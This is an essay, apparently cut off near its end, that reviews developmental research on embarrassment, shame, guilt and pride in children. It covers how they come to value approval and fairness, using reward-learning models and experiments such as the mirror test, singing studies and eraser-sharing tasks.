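# What the development of shame and embarrassment reveals about learned social values

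## Shame, embarrassment and the idea of a learned value

Embarrassment, shame, guilt and pride are emotions about ourselves as others see us, or might see us. Psychologists call them self-conscious emotions. They help make people care about rules and opinions that the senses cannot detect. Researchers disagree about how this concern develops, and engineers who train AI models on people's approval face a similar question.

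Suppose a four-year-old comes home from nursery with a drawing of a horse that another child made. Her father thinks she drew it and praises her drawing. She can keep quiet and enjoy the praise, or tell him that another child drew it. If she wants only approval, she already has it, but if she wants to deserve approval, the praise means little to her and may even make her uncomfortable.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith wrote that people want to be praised and, separately, want to deserve praise even if nobody ever gives it. Someone who applauds us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person". Smith believed that nature gave people "an original desire to please", but that this desire alone would have taught them only to look fit for society, by faking virtue and hiding vice. He thought the wish to deserve praise came from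 admiring other people and wanting to be what we admire, which requires looking at our own conduct as a spectator would. Smith was drawing on his observation of adults, and these remarks do not establish how much of either desire a child has to learn.

### The four emotions

Nikolić and Hepach (2026), in *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, review the evidence on these emotions from birth to age eight. Embarrassment comes in two forms. Exposure embarrassment needs only attention from others. For example, a diner whose friends suddenly sing "Happy Birthday" may want to hide despite having done nothing wrong. Evaluative embarrassment comes from thinking that others may judge you badly, as when the same diner knocks over a glass. Observers have seen babies only a few months old smile and turn away when an adult compliments them, which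 may be an early kind of exposure embarrassment. However, the studies lacked control conditions to rule out simple overexcitement. Evaluative embarrassment seems to begin around age three or four.

Guilt follows harm to someone else and brings a wish to repair it. The guilty person thinks she did a bad thing, rather than that she is a bad person. In one experiment that Nikolić and Hepach describe, two- and three-year-olds saw another person's block tower collapse after either they or an adult accidentally knocked it down. The three-year-olds did more to repair the tower when they had knocked it down themselves. The two-year-olds did not, so their help may have come from sympathy rather than guilt.

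People who feel shame feel that their whole self has failed. They look down, let their shoulders drop and try to get away from others. Shame can arise without a victim. Three-year-old boys, for example, showed signs of shame after failing an impossible task that adults had presented as easy. An audience makes shame worse but has less effect on guilt.

Pride is pleasure in a success that a person credits to their own efforts. By this definition, the girl with the borrowed horse can be pleased by her father's words, but she has nothing to be proud of. Two-year-olds stood taller both after helping someone and after watching another person help, while five-year-olds stood taller only after helping.

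All of this depends on inferring emotions from behaviour, and a toddler who avoids an adult after breaking a toy may be frightened rather than ashamed. Theorists also disagree about what triggers these emotions. Sznycer, in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019), contrasts two schools. Attributional theorists hold that the emotion depends on how a person explains her own failure. For example, a student who blames a failed exam on too little work feels guilt, while one who blames it on stupidity feels shame. Evolutionary theorists, including Sznycer, explain both emotions through relations with other people. They hold that guilt arises when someone has given too little weight to the welfare of a person who matters to her, whether or not that person will ever know. Shame responds to the threat of devaluation, which means that other people come to care less about one's welfare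 or company. If they are right, keeping a failure secret should relieve shame much more than guilt.

### Reward, and a sweet drink without calories

Researchers who study learning in animals or AI use "reward" to mean a signal that changes how likely the learner is to repeat what it has just done, and they call that change reinforcement. A primary reward, such as sweetness, comes from innate machinery. A learned reward is one that became rewarding because it predicted a primary one, as the chime of an ice-cream van does for many children. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* explains that when a neutral cue repeatedly comes just before something rewarding, the brain's reward system starts to respond to the cue, often instead of to the thing it predicts.

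A reward signal acts on the learner's tendencies, whereas a goal is an outcome that the learner has in mind and acts to bring about. The word "reward" blurs the two, and *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* follows an earlier proposal that splits reward into pleasure, learning and motivation. Two children whose parents have praised every picture they made might draw for different reasons, one because drawing itself has become attractive and the other to get the praise. They have the same history of reward, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them draw at home. But if both learn that no one will ever look at their pictures again, only the second loses her reason to draw.

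The simplest mathematical rule for learning from reward fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the learner currently expects from an act, and r is the reward that follows. The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is positive when the reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate. The rule has some biological support. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal prediction errors of this kind, according to Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, and monkeys and rodents repeat whatever behaviour activates those neurons.

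Suppose someone who has never tasted a certain diet drink takes five sips. Each sip is sweet, so r = 1 every time. Let α be 0.2 and V start at 0.

| Sip | V before | Prediction error (r − V) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

After n sips V equals 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so it keeps rising towards 1 even though the drink has supplied no energy, because the calculation doesn't include calories. Sweetness presumably became rewarding through evolution because sweet foods usually carry calories, which makes it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the learner was meant to get.

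Rats behave much as the rule implies. Colavita (1968), in *Saccharine preference in rats as a function of age and early experience*, let rats choose between tap water and a weak solution of saccharin, a sweetener without calories. Some rats had the saccharin for 165 days in a row, and their preference for it did not decline. Colavita concluded that the sweet taste was a primary reward. A learned reward should have faded over that time, because nothing nourishing followed it.

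The gut also influences the preference for sugar. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) found cells in the upper intestine of mice that respond to sugar and to sweetener by different chemical routes and pass the difference on to the vagus nerve, which runs to the brain. The mice's preference for sugar depended on the signal these cells send when they detect it. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that mice that start with two equally sweet solutions come to prefer the one with sugar within 48 hours, and that silencing the nerve pathway prevents this but leaves the inborn attraction to sweetness intact.

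Under the rule, sugar provides a second reward. If the gut adds 0.5 to the 1 from the tongue, five sips of a sugary drink bring V to about 1.01, against 0.67 for the diet drink. The gut's check raises the value of the sugary drink without changing that of the diet drink. Most of this evidence comes from rodents, and the review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that nobody has established that the same mechanisms determine what children eat.

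### The same rule applied to praise

V now stands for the value the girl expects from showing her father a picture, and r is 1 whenever he is delighted. Five delighted reactions take V to 0.67, as five sips did, but r comes from a different source. Sugar touches a receptor on the tongue, and there is no receptor for admiration. "Lovely horse" may express delight, politeness or sarcasm, depending on what her father thinks. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the same difficulty in an adult who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He feels shame, although the innate parts of his brain can have no built-in idea of a scientist or of admiration. Explaining how those parts could recognise approval at all is a hard problem in itself.

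Experimenters usually get round it by using a smile. *Reduced effects of social feedback on learning in Turner syndrome* (Björlin Avdic, Strannegård and colleagues, 2023) compared 35 women with Turner syndrome, a condition in which all or part of one X chromosome is missing, with 37 women without it. The women chose repeatedly between two balloons, one of which won two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. In one round a win brought up an animation of a smiling woman, and in another a pile of gold coins. The learning rule described the women's choices better than a model of random choice did. The women without the syndrome switched between balloons more and learned less well when the feedback was a smile than when it was coins. Those with Turner syndrome learned about equally well from both.

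So the rule can describe learning from a smiling face. But the smile was a cartoon with the words "you won!" beside it, and it didn't express anyone's opinion of the player. The experiment doesn't show whether a real person's approval works the same way.

The rule has no term for who drew the horse, a gap that resembles the missing calories. If her father is delighted, r is 1 whether or not she drew the picture. When the praise is unearned, the act just before it is keeping quiet, so five such occasions would give silence a value of 0.67.

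Her father could provide a check by finding out what she hid. If his disappointment counts as −1, one discovery lowers the value of silence from 0.67 to about 0.34. But a parent discovers only some of what a child hides, whereas the gut tests every mouthful. With rewards of +1 and −1, the value of silence settles around 1 − 2p, where p is the fraction of times he finds out, so it stays positive as long as he finds out less than half the time. For the rule to favour honesty more reliably, something in the girl herself would have to distinguish earned praise from unearned.

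### Three explanations of why approval matters

One explanation is that approval is a learned reward. A baby gets milk, warmth and smiles from the same people, and the smiles become rewarding because of what comes with them. Attempts to produce this effect deliberately have had mixed results. *A comparison of two pairing procedures to establish praise as a reinforcer* describes researchers pairing words of praise with food that people with intellectual disabilities liked. Simple pairing failed to make praise rewarding for three of four people, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Praise does not always work on other children either. In *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, it was an effective reward for only two of six preschoolers, and for none of the three without a diagnosis. These samples are tiny, and an experimenter's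 set phrases may convey very little approval, so the results are only weak evidence against the idea.

A learned reward of this kind gives a child no new reason to behave well when nobody is watching. Each unseen good deed brings r = 0, and V loses a fifth of its value, falling from 0.67 to about 0.22 after five of them. A child who can tell when she is alone should also learn separate values for being good in company and in private, and she would then behave differently in the two settings.

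A second possibility is that approval is an innate reward that takes a learned model of other minds as its input. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes a version of this called Approval Reward in *Social drives 2*. A child has to learn who her father is and what pleases him, but she does not have to learn to enjoy his being pleased. Approval should therefore stay rewarding even if it leads to nothing else, as saccharin did for Colavita's rats. Byrnes adds that just imagining an admired person's reaction produces a faint version of the same reward. The theory is speculative, and nobody has yet identified some of the groups of neurons it requires.

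On this account, being alone weakens the motive but does not remove it. Byrnes compares the remaining reluctance to the unease of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which does not stop at once even if you know the spider cannot get out. He also expects people to break rules more readily when they are confident of getting away with it. How well a child behaves alone would depend on whose reaction she imagines and how vividly she imagines it.

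The remaining explanation is that children infer standards from other people's reactions and then adopt them. A boy who sees his sister scolded for lying can work out the rule without being rewarded or punished himself. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms people use to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. Researchers disagree about whether evolution produced these mechanisms specifically for rules, and Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues for an account based on cultural evolution instead. Children could adopt standards on either account. A child who has adopted a standard has internalised it. She follows it even when she expects nobody to find out, so being alone should make little difference to what she does.

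But standards alone cannot fully explain shame. Smith observed that a sensible person takes little pleasure in praise he has not earned, yet may suffer terribly from a false accusation. His example was Jean Calas, who was put to death in Toulouse for a murder he had not committed and seemed to mind the disgrace more than the execution. Calas had broken no standard of his own, but what other people believed about him still hurt him.

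Secrecy alone often won't distinguish an innate reward from an adopted standard, because a child can imagine an audience even when she is alone. Changing the audience's opinion helps. If the people she admires stop caring about honesty, a child motivated by their imagined approval should gradually stop caring too, while a child who has made honesty her own standard should keep to it for longer. The explanations also make different predictions in the example of the borrowed horse. If approval is a learned reward, the girl should keep quiet as long as her father is unlikely to find out. If she has adopted a standard of honesty, she should tell him. If approval is an innate reward, her choice depends on whether she pictures her father smiling at her as he is now or knowing who drew the horse.

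## Toddlers at a mirror and children watching themselves sing

The three explanations of why approval matters require different mental abilities. A baby can find a smile rewarding as soon as she can recognise one. But a child needs some idea of herself as someone her father can have opinions about before she can picture what he would think if he knew who drew the horse. Psychologists have therefore tried to find out what children understand at the age when they first seem embarrassed.

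### Rouge on the nose

In the best-known test of whether a toddler has an idea of herself, an adult secretly dabs rouge on the child's nose and then puts her in front of a mirror. If she touches her own nose rather than the glass, she presumably recognizes the face as her own.

In *Self development and self-conscious emotions*, Lewis, Sullivan and colleagues (1989) gave this test to two groups of toddlers and also watched them in situations likely to make them wary or embarrassed. The first group was 27 children aged 9 to 24 months. A stranger walked up to each child, which often frightens children of that age, and each child spent time in front of a mirror, which the researchers expected to be embarrassing. The second group was 44 children aged 22 months. They went through the same two situations and three more: an adult showered them with compliments, and their mother and the experimenter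 each asked them to dance.

The researchers counted a child as embarrassed if she smiled, looked away and fiddled with her hair, clothes or face, and as wary if she went quiet and still. In both groups, embarrassment was more common among the children who touched their noses, but wariness had no such link with self-recognition. Embarrassment therefore seemed to require some idea of oneself, while a toddler could apparently be afraid of a stranger without one.

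The second group provides the better evidence. In the first, the two-year-olds were more likely than the nine-month-olds to show most behaviours, so age alone could have produced the link. A child who doesn't know that the face in the mirror is hers also has little reason to be embarrassed by it. The children in the second group were all the same age, and the compliments and dancing didn't depend on a mirror. But this is still a correlation in 44 children, and some other ability that develops at around the same time could explain both behaviours.

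Michael Lewis, who led the study, thinks self-conscious emotions develop in two stages. Between about 15 and 24 months, children begin to recognise themselves in mirrors, say "me" and "mine", and play elaborate games of pretend. Lewis treats all three as signs of self-awareness, which he thinks makes exposure embarrassment, envy and empathy possible. In the second stage, children learn the standards, rules and goals of the people around them and start to judge their own behaviour by them. Only then can they feel evaluative embarrassment, shame, guilt or pride. Saccardo, Grecucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Shame and development of self* that Lewis regards these standards as "inventions of the culture" that adults teach children. In this theory, a two-year-old whose grandmother asks her to dance squirms because everyone is looking at her, while at four she squirms because she might dance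 badly.

The theory holds that children cannot feel embarrassment before they are self-aware. Emotion Researcher's *The Development of Guilt as Repair in Childhood* describes this order as widely accepted, and adds that all typically developing children develop self-reflection by the end of their second year. Studies of younger babies and of children outside the West have since made both claims harder to defend.

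### Coy smiles in the first months

For *Coyness in early infancy* (2000), the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy filmed five babies at home once a week between the ages of 7 and 20 weeks. From two or three months, the babies sometimes smiled while turning their eyes and head away and raising an arm in a curve. They did this with familiar adults, strangers and their own reflections, and were more likely to do it when somebody had just started paying attention to them again. Babies of that age don't pass the rouge test, but their smiles looked so much like those of embarrassed toddlers that Reddy suggested the early smiles develop continuously into the later ones.

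Colonnesi and her co-authors found the same smiles in a larger study of 80 four-month-olds, *What coy smiles say about positive shyness in early infancy* (2013). They used a mirror to let each baby see only herself, only another person, or both. The babies gave more coy smiles to strangers than to their parents, and more when they could see themselves during the interaction. Shyness would explain both results, but a stranger is also more exciting than a parent, and two faces give a baby more to take in than one.

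*The Early Ontogeny of Self-Conscious Emotions During Infancy*, a preprint, reports that babies gave more coy smiles at six months than at fifteen months when adults lavished compliments on them. The study tested 103 babies at the younger age and 77 at the older. If coy smiles were an early form of embarrassment that grew along with self-awareness, they should have become more common with age. To see whether mothers had shaped the reaction, the researchers also measured how readily a mother talked about her baby's thoughts and feelings, and how well the pair's good moods matched. Neither predicted the number of coy smiles, although babies with a more negative temperament gave fewer of them. These results offer no support for the idea that babies learn to be coy from their mothers, but two measures from one session could easily have missed the relevant experience.

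None of these studies rules out overexcitement, since people usually compliment a baby in an excited voice, with their faces close to hers. An experimenter could test this by speaking just as warmly and loudly about something other than the baby. Nikolić and Hepach describe the same problem in a study of facial temperature in ten two-month-olds. The babies' faces warmed more with a stranger than with their mothers, but this also happened during play and neutral interactions, so the warming wasn't specific to being the centre of attention.

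Nikolić and Hepach still consider it a serious possibility that these babies are embarrassed. Long before a baby can recognise her face, she may have an implicit sense of herself, meaning that her brain distinguishes what happens to her from what happens elsewhere. That might be enough for rudimentary embarrassment. Lewis's theory would then be wrong about when exposure embarrassment begins, but it could still be right that evaluative embarrassment comes later and needs more understanding.

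### What the mirror test leaves out

Lewis's first stage depends heavily on the mirror test, and children's success on it varies widely from place to place. *Cultural differences in self-awareness* (2012) summarises the comparisons. Children aged 16 to 21 months in German and Indian cities passed more often than those in rural India and Cameroon. In another study, of children aged 18 months to six years, hardly any in some non-Western places spontaneously reached for the mark. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests*, which covers the second study, mentions children in Fiji and Kenya and says they could probably tell themselves apart from other people.

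Toddlers ranked differently on a more physical and social test of self-awareness, in which they had to work out that their own bodies were in the way. According to the British Psychological Society, Josephine Ross and her colleagues studied 33 mothers and toddlers in rural Zambia, 31 in Dundee and 22 in Istanbul, with children aged 15 to 18 months, and the Zambian toddlers did best on this test. Cebioğlu and Broesch (2021), in *Explaining cross-cultural variation in mirror self-recognition*, treat the differences as systematic and ask whether children's early social experience produces them. Toddlers whose mothers mostly hold and move them may learn about themselves through their bodies, while those whose mothers mostly talk to them from a distance may learn more about how they look.

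A child can also recognise herself and still leave the mark alone, because she sees nothing wrong with it. Philippe Rochat and two colleagues tested this in 2012 by comparing the usual version, in which only the child wore a mark, with one in which the experimenter and the child's parent wore one too. The children passed about equally often in both versions, but those who saw marked adults hesitated more before taking their own marks off. They seemed to be checking whether the mark was out of place.

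A toddler who touches the rouge has recognised herself, but she probably also minds looking odd, and a toddler who minds looking odd is more likely to be embarrassed when adults stare at her. Lewis and colleagues might therefore have found a link between touching the rouge and embarrassment because some 22-month-olds already care how they look. If so, the mirror test, which Lewis uses to mark his first stage, would also measure a little of what he places in his second.

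### A teddy bear with a loose arm

Guilt and shame are harder to study than embarrassment, because the child has to believe that she has done something wrong. In the 1990s researchers began giving two- to four-year-olds a teddy bear that the experimenter claimed to treasure, rigged so that an arm fell off when the child played with it. Some children tried to fix the bear and admitted breaking it, which resembles guilt. Others looked away and avoided the experimenter, which resembles shame. More recent studies have found both reactions in children as young as 18 months.

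Nikolić and Hepach describe two studies in which children who had tried to make amends later helped the experimenter more with an unrelated task, and those who had avoided her helped less. This doesn't establish that guilt makes children kinder or that shame makes them withdraw, because the studies had no comparison group of children who saw the bear break without thinking it was their fault. General distress could therefore explain why some children helped less. Some children are also bolder with adults than others, which could explain the difference too.

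The tower study addressed this problem. Three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, repaired more when they had caused the collapse themselves. In other conditions, the child or the adult did the same thing without harming anyone, and the children repaired less, so they weren't repairing just because they liked building. A further experiment measured children's pupil size as a sign of arousal. After three-year-olds accidentally harmed someone, their arousal fell when they repaired the damage themselves but stayed high when somebody else did. When another person had caused the harm, who repaired it made no such difference.

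A child who only wanted the victim to have her tower back should have been equally relieved whoever rebuilt it. The three-year-olds wanted to rebuild it themselves, perhaps because they felt responsible or because they wanted the victim to see them putting things right. The experiment can't separate these motives. To feel guilty, though, a child only has to know that she hurt someone; she doesn't need a view about what the victim thinks of her.

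Three- to five-year-olds avoided the experimenter, a sign of shame, more after failing at a task than after breaking a toy. Researchers have recently added depth cameras, which track points on the body, to measure how far a child slumps. Four- and five-year-olds slumped both after failing to help someone who needed it and after failing to reach a goal of their own. Children aged three to five also slumped after asking an adult for a sticker that the adult needed and they did not. These children hadn't failed at anything, and their posture changed because of how fair their request was. That suggests they were already applying a standard to themselves, although posture alone can't show whether they felt ashamed, guilty or just sad.

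### Singing before two researchers

Comparing how people react alone and in front of others should show how far embarrassment depends on an audience. Riddell, Nikolić and Kret (2025), in *Putting the Social in Emotions*, did this with 71 children aged about three and a half to five, 71 aged eight to ten, and 73 adults. Everyone sang a song of their choice to a camera for a minute. About ten minutes later they watched the recording, half alone and half with two researchers sitting about a metre away. The researchers compared the viewings rather than the singing because they couldn't leave the youngest children alone to sing.

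While the participants watched, a sensor below the cheekbone measured how much their skin warmed, to detect blushing. The researchers also filmed their faces and measured sweating and heart rhythm. The adults and older children rated their own embarrassment, but the youngest did not, because in pilot tests children of that age couldn't report it reliably.

Cheeks warmed more in front of the two researchers, but only by 0.07 per cent of the starting temperature, or a few hundredths of a degree Celsius. Adults and older children also said they were more embarrassed when the researchers were there. Sweating, heart rhythm and the amount of embarrassed smiling did not change. Riddell and colleagues suggest that people with an audience tried to keep a straight face, which is much easier than stopping a blush.

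The researchers had expected the audience to matter less to younger children, and they found no sign that it did. But the audience effect comes from all three age groups combined, so it doesn't quite show that an audience mattered to four-year-olds. Twelve of the youngest children also refused the cheek sensor, which may have removed some of the shyest. The researchers had replaced the analysis they registered in advance, and the audience effect on cheek temperature was weak enough that the experiment should be repeated. The people who watched alone knew that the researchers had filmed them singing, so they may have imagined an audience. If so, the experiment underestimates how much other people contribute to embarrassment.

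The same participants watched a second video, in which they solved a puzzle and heard that they had done better than nearly everyone else. The researchers gave everyone this false praise to make them proud. An audience made no difference to any measure of pride. But most participants showed no visible pride, and signs of embarrassment were about as common as signs of pride. A different study, described by Nikolić and Hepach, found that five-year-olds stood taller after helping someone if two adults were watching. An audience may therefore affect pride when the success has only just happened, and the puzzle video was probably a poor test of this.

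During the one-minute singing video, the eight- to ten-year-olds looked embarrassed for about nine seconds longer than the youngest children and six seconds longer than the adults. They didn't report more embarrassment than the adults or blush more, so they may have been worse at hiding it. Their displays fit an earlier experiment by Somerville and colleagues (2013), in which participants believed someone about their own age was watching them. Self-reported embarrassment and bodily arousal were highest in adolescence and lower in early adulthood. Since toddlers already show embarrassment and adolescents understand other minds much better, that understanding alone can't explain why embarrassment peaks in the teens and then declines. Adolescents may care more about what their peers think, or may have had less practice at putting up with embarrassment.

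### Karaoke in a brain scanner

Darwin believed that people blush because they think about what others think of them. Some later researchers suspect that blushing is a quick emotional reaction to being exposed that doesn't require such thought. If Darwin was right, people who blush more should have more activity in brain areas used to work out what others are thinking, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. If the other theory is right, the extra activity should be in areas involved in emotional arousal, such as the anterior insula and the brain stem.

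In *The blushing brain*, Nikolić, di Plinio and colleagues (2024) invited young women aged 16 to 20 to take part in "a social task", then asked them to sing karaoke. Music experts had picked the songs for being very hard to sing. On a later visit, 40 of the women lay in a scanner and watched clips of themselves, of another participant who sang about as well, and of a professional singer. The researchers told them that other participants were watching their performance in scanners nearby.

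The women's cheeks warmed about three hundredths of a degree more when they watched themselves than when they watched the professional. The difference between watching themselves and the equally bad singer was less certain, possibly because some of the women were embarrassed for her. Women who blushed more had more activity in part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and in the left paracentral lobule, near the top. Activity in their visual areas also followed the videos more closely, which may mean they were paying closer attention. Blushing was not associated with more activity in the areas used for thinking about other minds. One of these areas, the medial prefrontal cortex, was less active when the women watched themselves than when they watched the others.

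Nikolić and colleagues conclude that blushing may not need elaborate reasoning about what other people think. The scan is useful evidence for that, but it doesn't rule out Darwin's explanation. The brain areas that distinguished the women who blushed more were not the ones the researchers had predicted from the arousal theory. When they compared individual clips, they did find that warmer cheeks went with activity in part of the brain stem, but that part helps control body temperature and receives sensations from the face, so it might be active whatever had warmed the cheeks. With 40 participants, the study could reliably detect only fairly strong relationships. The researchers also warn that areas involved in arousal, attention and thinking about others overlap, so the location of activity is an uncertain guide to the mental process behind it.

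Every woman believed that others were watching her sing. If they all thought about those viewers to a similar extent, that thought could have been necessary for every blush without predicting who blushed most. The women who blushed more also didn't say they had been more embarrassed. So blushing may not require much thought about other people, but this experiment can't show that the same is true of feeling embarrassed.

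### What an embarrassed child has to understand

The table lists the approximate age at which each reaction appears and the minimum a child seems to need for it. Nearly all the ages come from studies of Western children, and the first row holds only if coy smiles are more than overexcitement.

| Age | Reaction | Least it seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| First months | Smiling and turning away when adults pay attention | Noticing attention |
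| 18–24 months | Embarrassment at compliments or a request to dance | Noticing that the attention is on oneself |
| About 3 years | Repairing more after causing the damage oneself | Knowing that one caused harm |
| About 3 years | Slumping after failing an "easy" task | A standard that one has failed to meet |
| About 5 years | Recognising shame in somebody else | An idea of how that person thinks others see them |

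The last row comes from research that Saccardo and colleagues review. Children who were better at recognising when someone would feel ashamed in front of others were also better at understanding second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about beliefs, such as a boy's mistaken belief that his teacher thinks he broke a window. Boys with autism who had difficulty understanding other minds also had difficulty recognising self-conscious emotions. But recognising an emotion in others is a different skill from having it. At around three, children slump after failing. They don't reliably understand other people's shame until two years later, so they probably don't need to understand second-order beliefs to feel something like shame themselves.

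Exposure embarrassment probably needs no model of other people's judgements. A child who hides her face when everyone sings to her has to notice that they are all looking at her, but she can do that from their eyes and voices without guessing what they think. Whether she also needs the self-awareness that Lewis had in mind is less clear, because the best evidence for it comes from a test that partly measures whether children mind looking odd. Evaluative embarrassment, by definition, does need a model of other people's judgements, but the model might be quite crude. A four-year-old could expect adults to dislike bad singing without working out what these two adults have heard or how much they know about music.

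The singing experiment could not separate exposure embarrassment from evaluative embarrassment, because the researchers sitting beside the participants could both see and judge them. It might help if the two researchers wore headphones and visibly listened to something else while the child's recording played. Just as many people would be watching her, but they couldn't hear whether she sang in tune. Exposure embarrassment should then stay about the same, while evaluative embarrassment should fall, but only in children old enough to realise that the researchers can't hear the song.

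## Children who want to look fair

A child who expects other people to judge her can behave well, or she can make sure they see only her good behaviour. Smith distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Nobody can observe these motives directly, but they can lead to different behaviour when an onlooker is absent or, like the father who praised the borrowed horse, misinformed. Psychologists have therefore varied what an onlooker sees or knows and recorded what children do.

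### Toddlers with a toy robot

The youngest children in these experiments were 14 to 24 months old. In *Emergence and Cognitive Correlates of Evaluative Audience Perception*, Botto (2020) describes how she and Philippe Rochat showed them a toy robot that moved when somebody pressed a remote control. In their 2018 paper, an experimenter cheered after pressing one remote and said "Oh no!" after pressing the other. She then let the toddler play while she either watched or turned her back and pretended to read a magazine. The toddlers tended to use the remote she had cheered when she was watching, and the other one when her back was turned. When she said "oh wow" after pressing either remote, it no longer mattered whether she watched.

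Botto doubts that fear of punishment explains this, because frightened toddlers should have avoided the disliked remote altogether. But a toddler who feared a scolding might instead wait to use it until the experimenter looked away. She also might not have thought that the experimenter was judging her. The experimenter had said "Oh no!" about the robot, so the toddler may just have learned that this remote made the experimenter unhappy.

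Botto later tested another 59 toddlers, aged 14 to 27 months. Of these, 58 per cent pressed the disliked remote more when the experimenter wasn't watching. That is not very impressive, because toddlers in this study generally pressed more when she looked away. The full pattern, pressing the liked remote more when watched and the disliked one more when not, was reliable only among toddlers who showed some sign of three abilities: thinking of themselves as others see them, understanding what another person wants, and copying an adult's way of doing things. On average, they pressed the liked remote 4.6 times when the experimenter watched and 1.9 times when she didn't. They pressed the disliked remote 1.6 times when she watched and 5 times when she didn't. But only about ten toddlers showed all three abilities, so a few unusual children could have produced the result.

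### Telling the right person

By three or four, children can work out which of two people has the lower opinion of them. Asaba and Gweon (2022), in *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, gave 70 children of this age a musical toy that the researchers secretly controlled. Each child failed to make it play while one adult watched, then succeeded while another watched. The main experimenter came back with photographs of both adults and asked half the children which one thought they could work the toy. Of these children, 74 per cent chose the adult who had seen them succeed. She asked the other half which adult she should tell that they could work it, and 69 per cent chose the one who had seen them fail.

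A second experiment tested whether children only wanted to tell somebody something new. An adult watched a child fail with a toy, and either stayed to see the child succeed or left just beforehand. While the adult was away, the child learned to work a second toy, and then chose one of the two to show her. The adult would have learned more from the second toy, which she had never seen working. Only 28 per cent of children chose the first toy when the adult had already seen them succeed with it, compared with 55 per cent when she had missed the success.

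As far as these children knew, they could work the toy, so they were correcting a mistake. The girl with the borrowed horse faced a harder case, because the adult thought too well of her. Asaba and Gweon compared the two cases in their last experiment and found that children were more inclined to correct an opinion that was too low than one that was too high. This result was weaker when the researchers included children who couldn't remember what the adult had seen.

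### Stickers, grapes and an audience

An audience can also affect whether children take things that aren't theirs. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, asked 96 children aged about five to fill in a sheet of stickers. Half the children were one star short, and the only spare star was on a sheet the experimenter had set aside for another child. Children who were alone took it in 24 per cent of trials, and those with an unfamiliar six-year-old watching took it in 4 per cent. The other children had a spare star, which they could keep or leave for the next child. They left it in 11 per cent of trials when they were alone and 28 per cent when someone was watching, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

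The researchers chose a child as the onlooker because she had no authority to punish anyone, though she could still have told a teacher. Good and Shaw (2022) also warn that children may behave better in front of others to avoid punishment or earn a reward, but they think other experiments point to a more sophisticated motive. In one of these, preschoolers who heard they had a reputation for being good cheated less in a guessing game, which meant giving up rewards. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, this happened even when nobody was watching, whereas telling children they had a reputation for being smart led to more lying. If the children had simply been following a rule against cheating and lying, it should not have mattered which reputation they were told they had.

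Engelmann and colleagues also tested 14 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to move food away from a low-ranking female or, in other trials, to bring it within her reach. The chimpanzees deprived her of food in 20 per cent of trials when a high-ranking male was watching and 23 per cent when he wasn't. They helped her in 34 per cent of trials when he was watching and 36 per cent when he wasn't. The researchers suspect that chimpanzees are less able than children to think about what others think of them, and that they care less about it.

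However, the chimpanzees could never eat the food they took, because the apparatus moved it out of everyone's reach. The researchers designed it that way because they expected chimpanzees that could eat the food to steal it nearly every time. The chimpanzees therefore had little temptation to resist in front of the male, and he may not have cared whether a subordinate lost her grapes. An audience might matter more to chimpanzees if it could affect who would share food or form an alliance with them.

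### An eraser for the bin

In most sharing experiments, a child who acts fairly also acts generously. Shaw, Montinari and colleagues separated the two in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (2012; journal version 2014). They told children aged six to eight that they and an absent child had each won two erasers. The experimenter then fetched a fifth eraser and asked whether to give it to the child in the room or throw it away. Throwing it away kept the numbers equal but helped nobody.

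For other children, the experimenter gave the child one eraser and the absent child two. While the experimenter was out, a second adult gave the child another and said, "Shh, don't tell." Both children now had two erasers, but the experimenter didn't know that. If the child accepted the fifth eraser, she would have more than the absent child, but the experimenter would think they had the same number.

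Another group learned of the same kind of secret, but this time the absent child received the hidden eraser and would get the fifth one too. The researchers included this group to check whether children were simply afraid of exposing the second adult. In a second experiment, they left out the secret and just kept the erasers in envelopes, so a child could think the experimenter had forgotten how many there were.

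| What the experimenter knew | Who would get the extra eraser | Children who had it thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, first experiment | The child | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong about the numbers | The child | 5 of 20 |
| Wrong about the numbers | An absent child | 12 of 20 |
| Everything, second experiment | The child | 17 of 20 |
| Might have forgotten | The child | 9 of 20 |
| Might have forgotten | An absent child | 16 of 20 |

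Children were much less fair when they could profit without looking unfair. The last row suggests that the envelopes didn't make them lose count. With 20 children in each group, the differences between children who could benefit themselves and those who could benefit an absent child were only borderline significant, but they were in the same direction in both experiments.

When the experimenter was wrong about the numbers, five children refused the eraser, although she would have seen nothing unfair in their taking it. If they had cared only about how they looked to her, we would expect them to have taken it. They may have wanted to be fair, or they may have been afraid that she would discover the secret.

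### A coin behind a screen

The third experiment involved 566 children aged six to eleven at ten schools in the Treviso district of Italy. Each child had to divide two prizes, a coloured highlighter pencil and an ordinary pencil, between herself and another person. She could choose her prize straight away, or go behind a screen, flip a coin once and write down the result. The experimenter saw which method she chose but not how the coin landed. Nearly 90 per cent of those who didn't flip took the highlighter, so most children wanted it.

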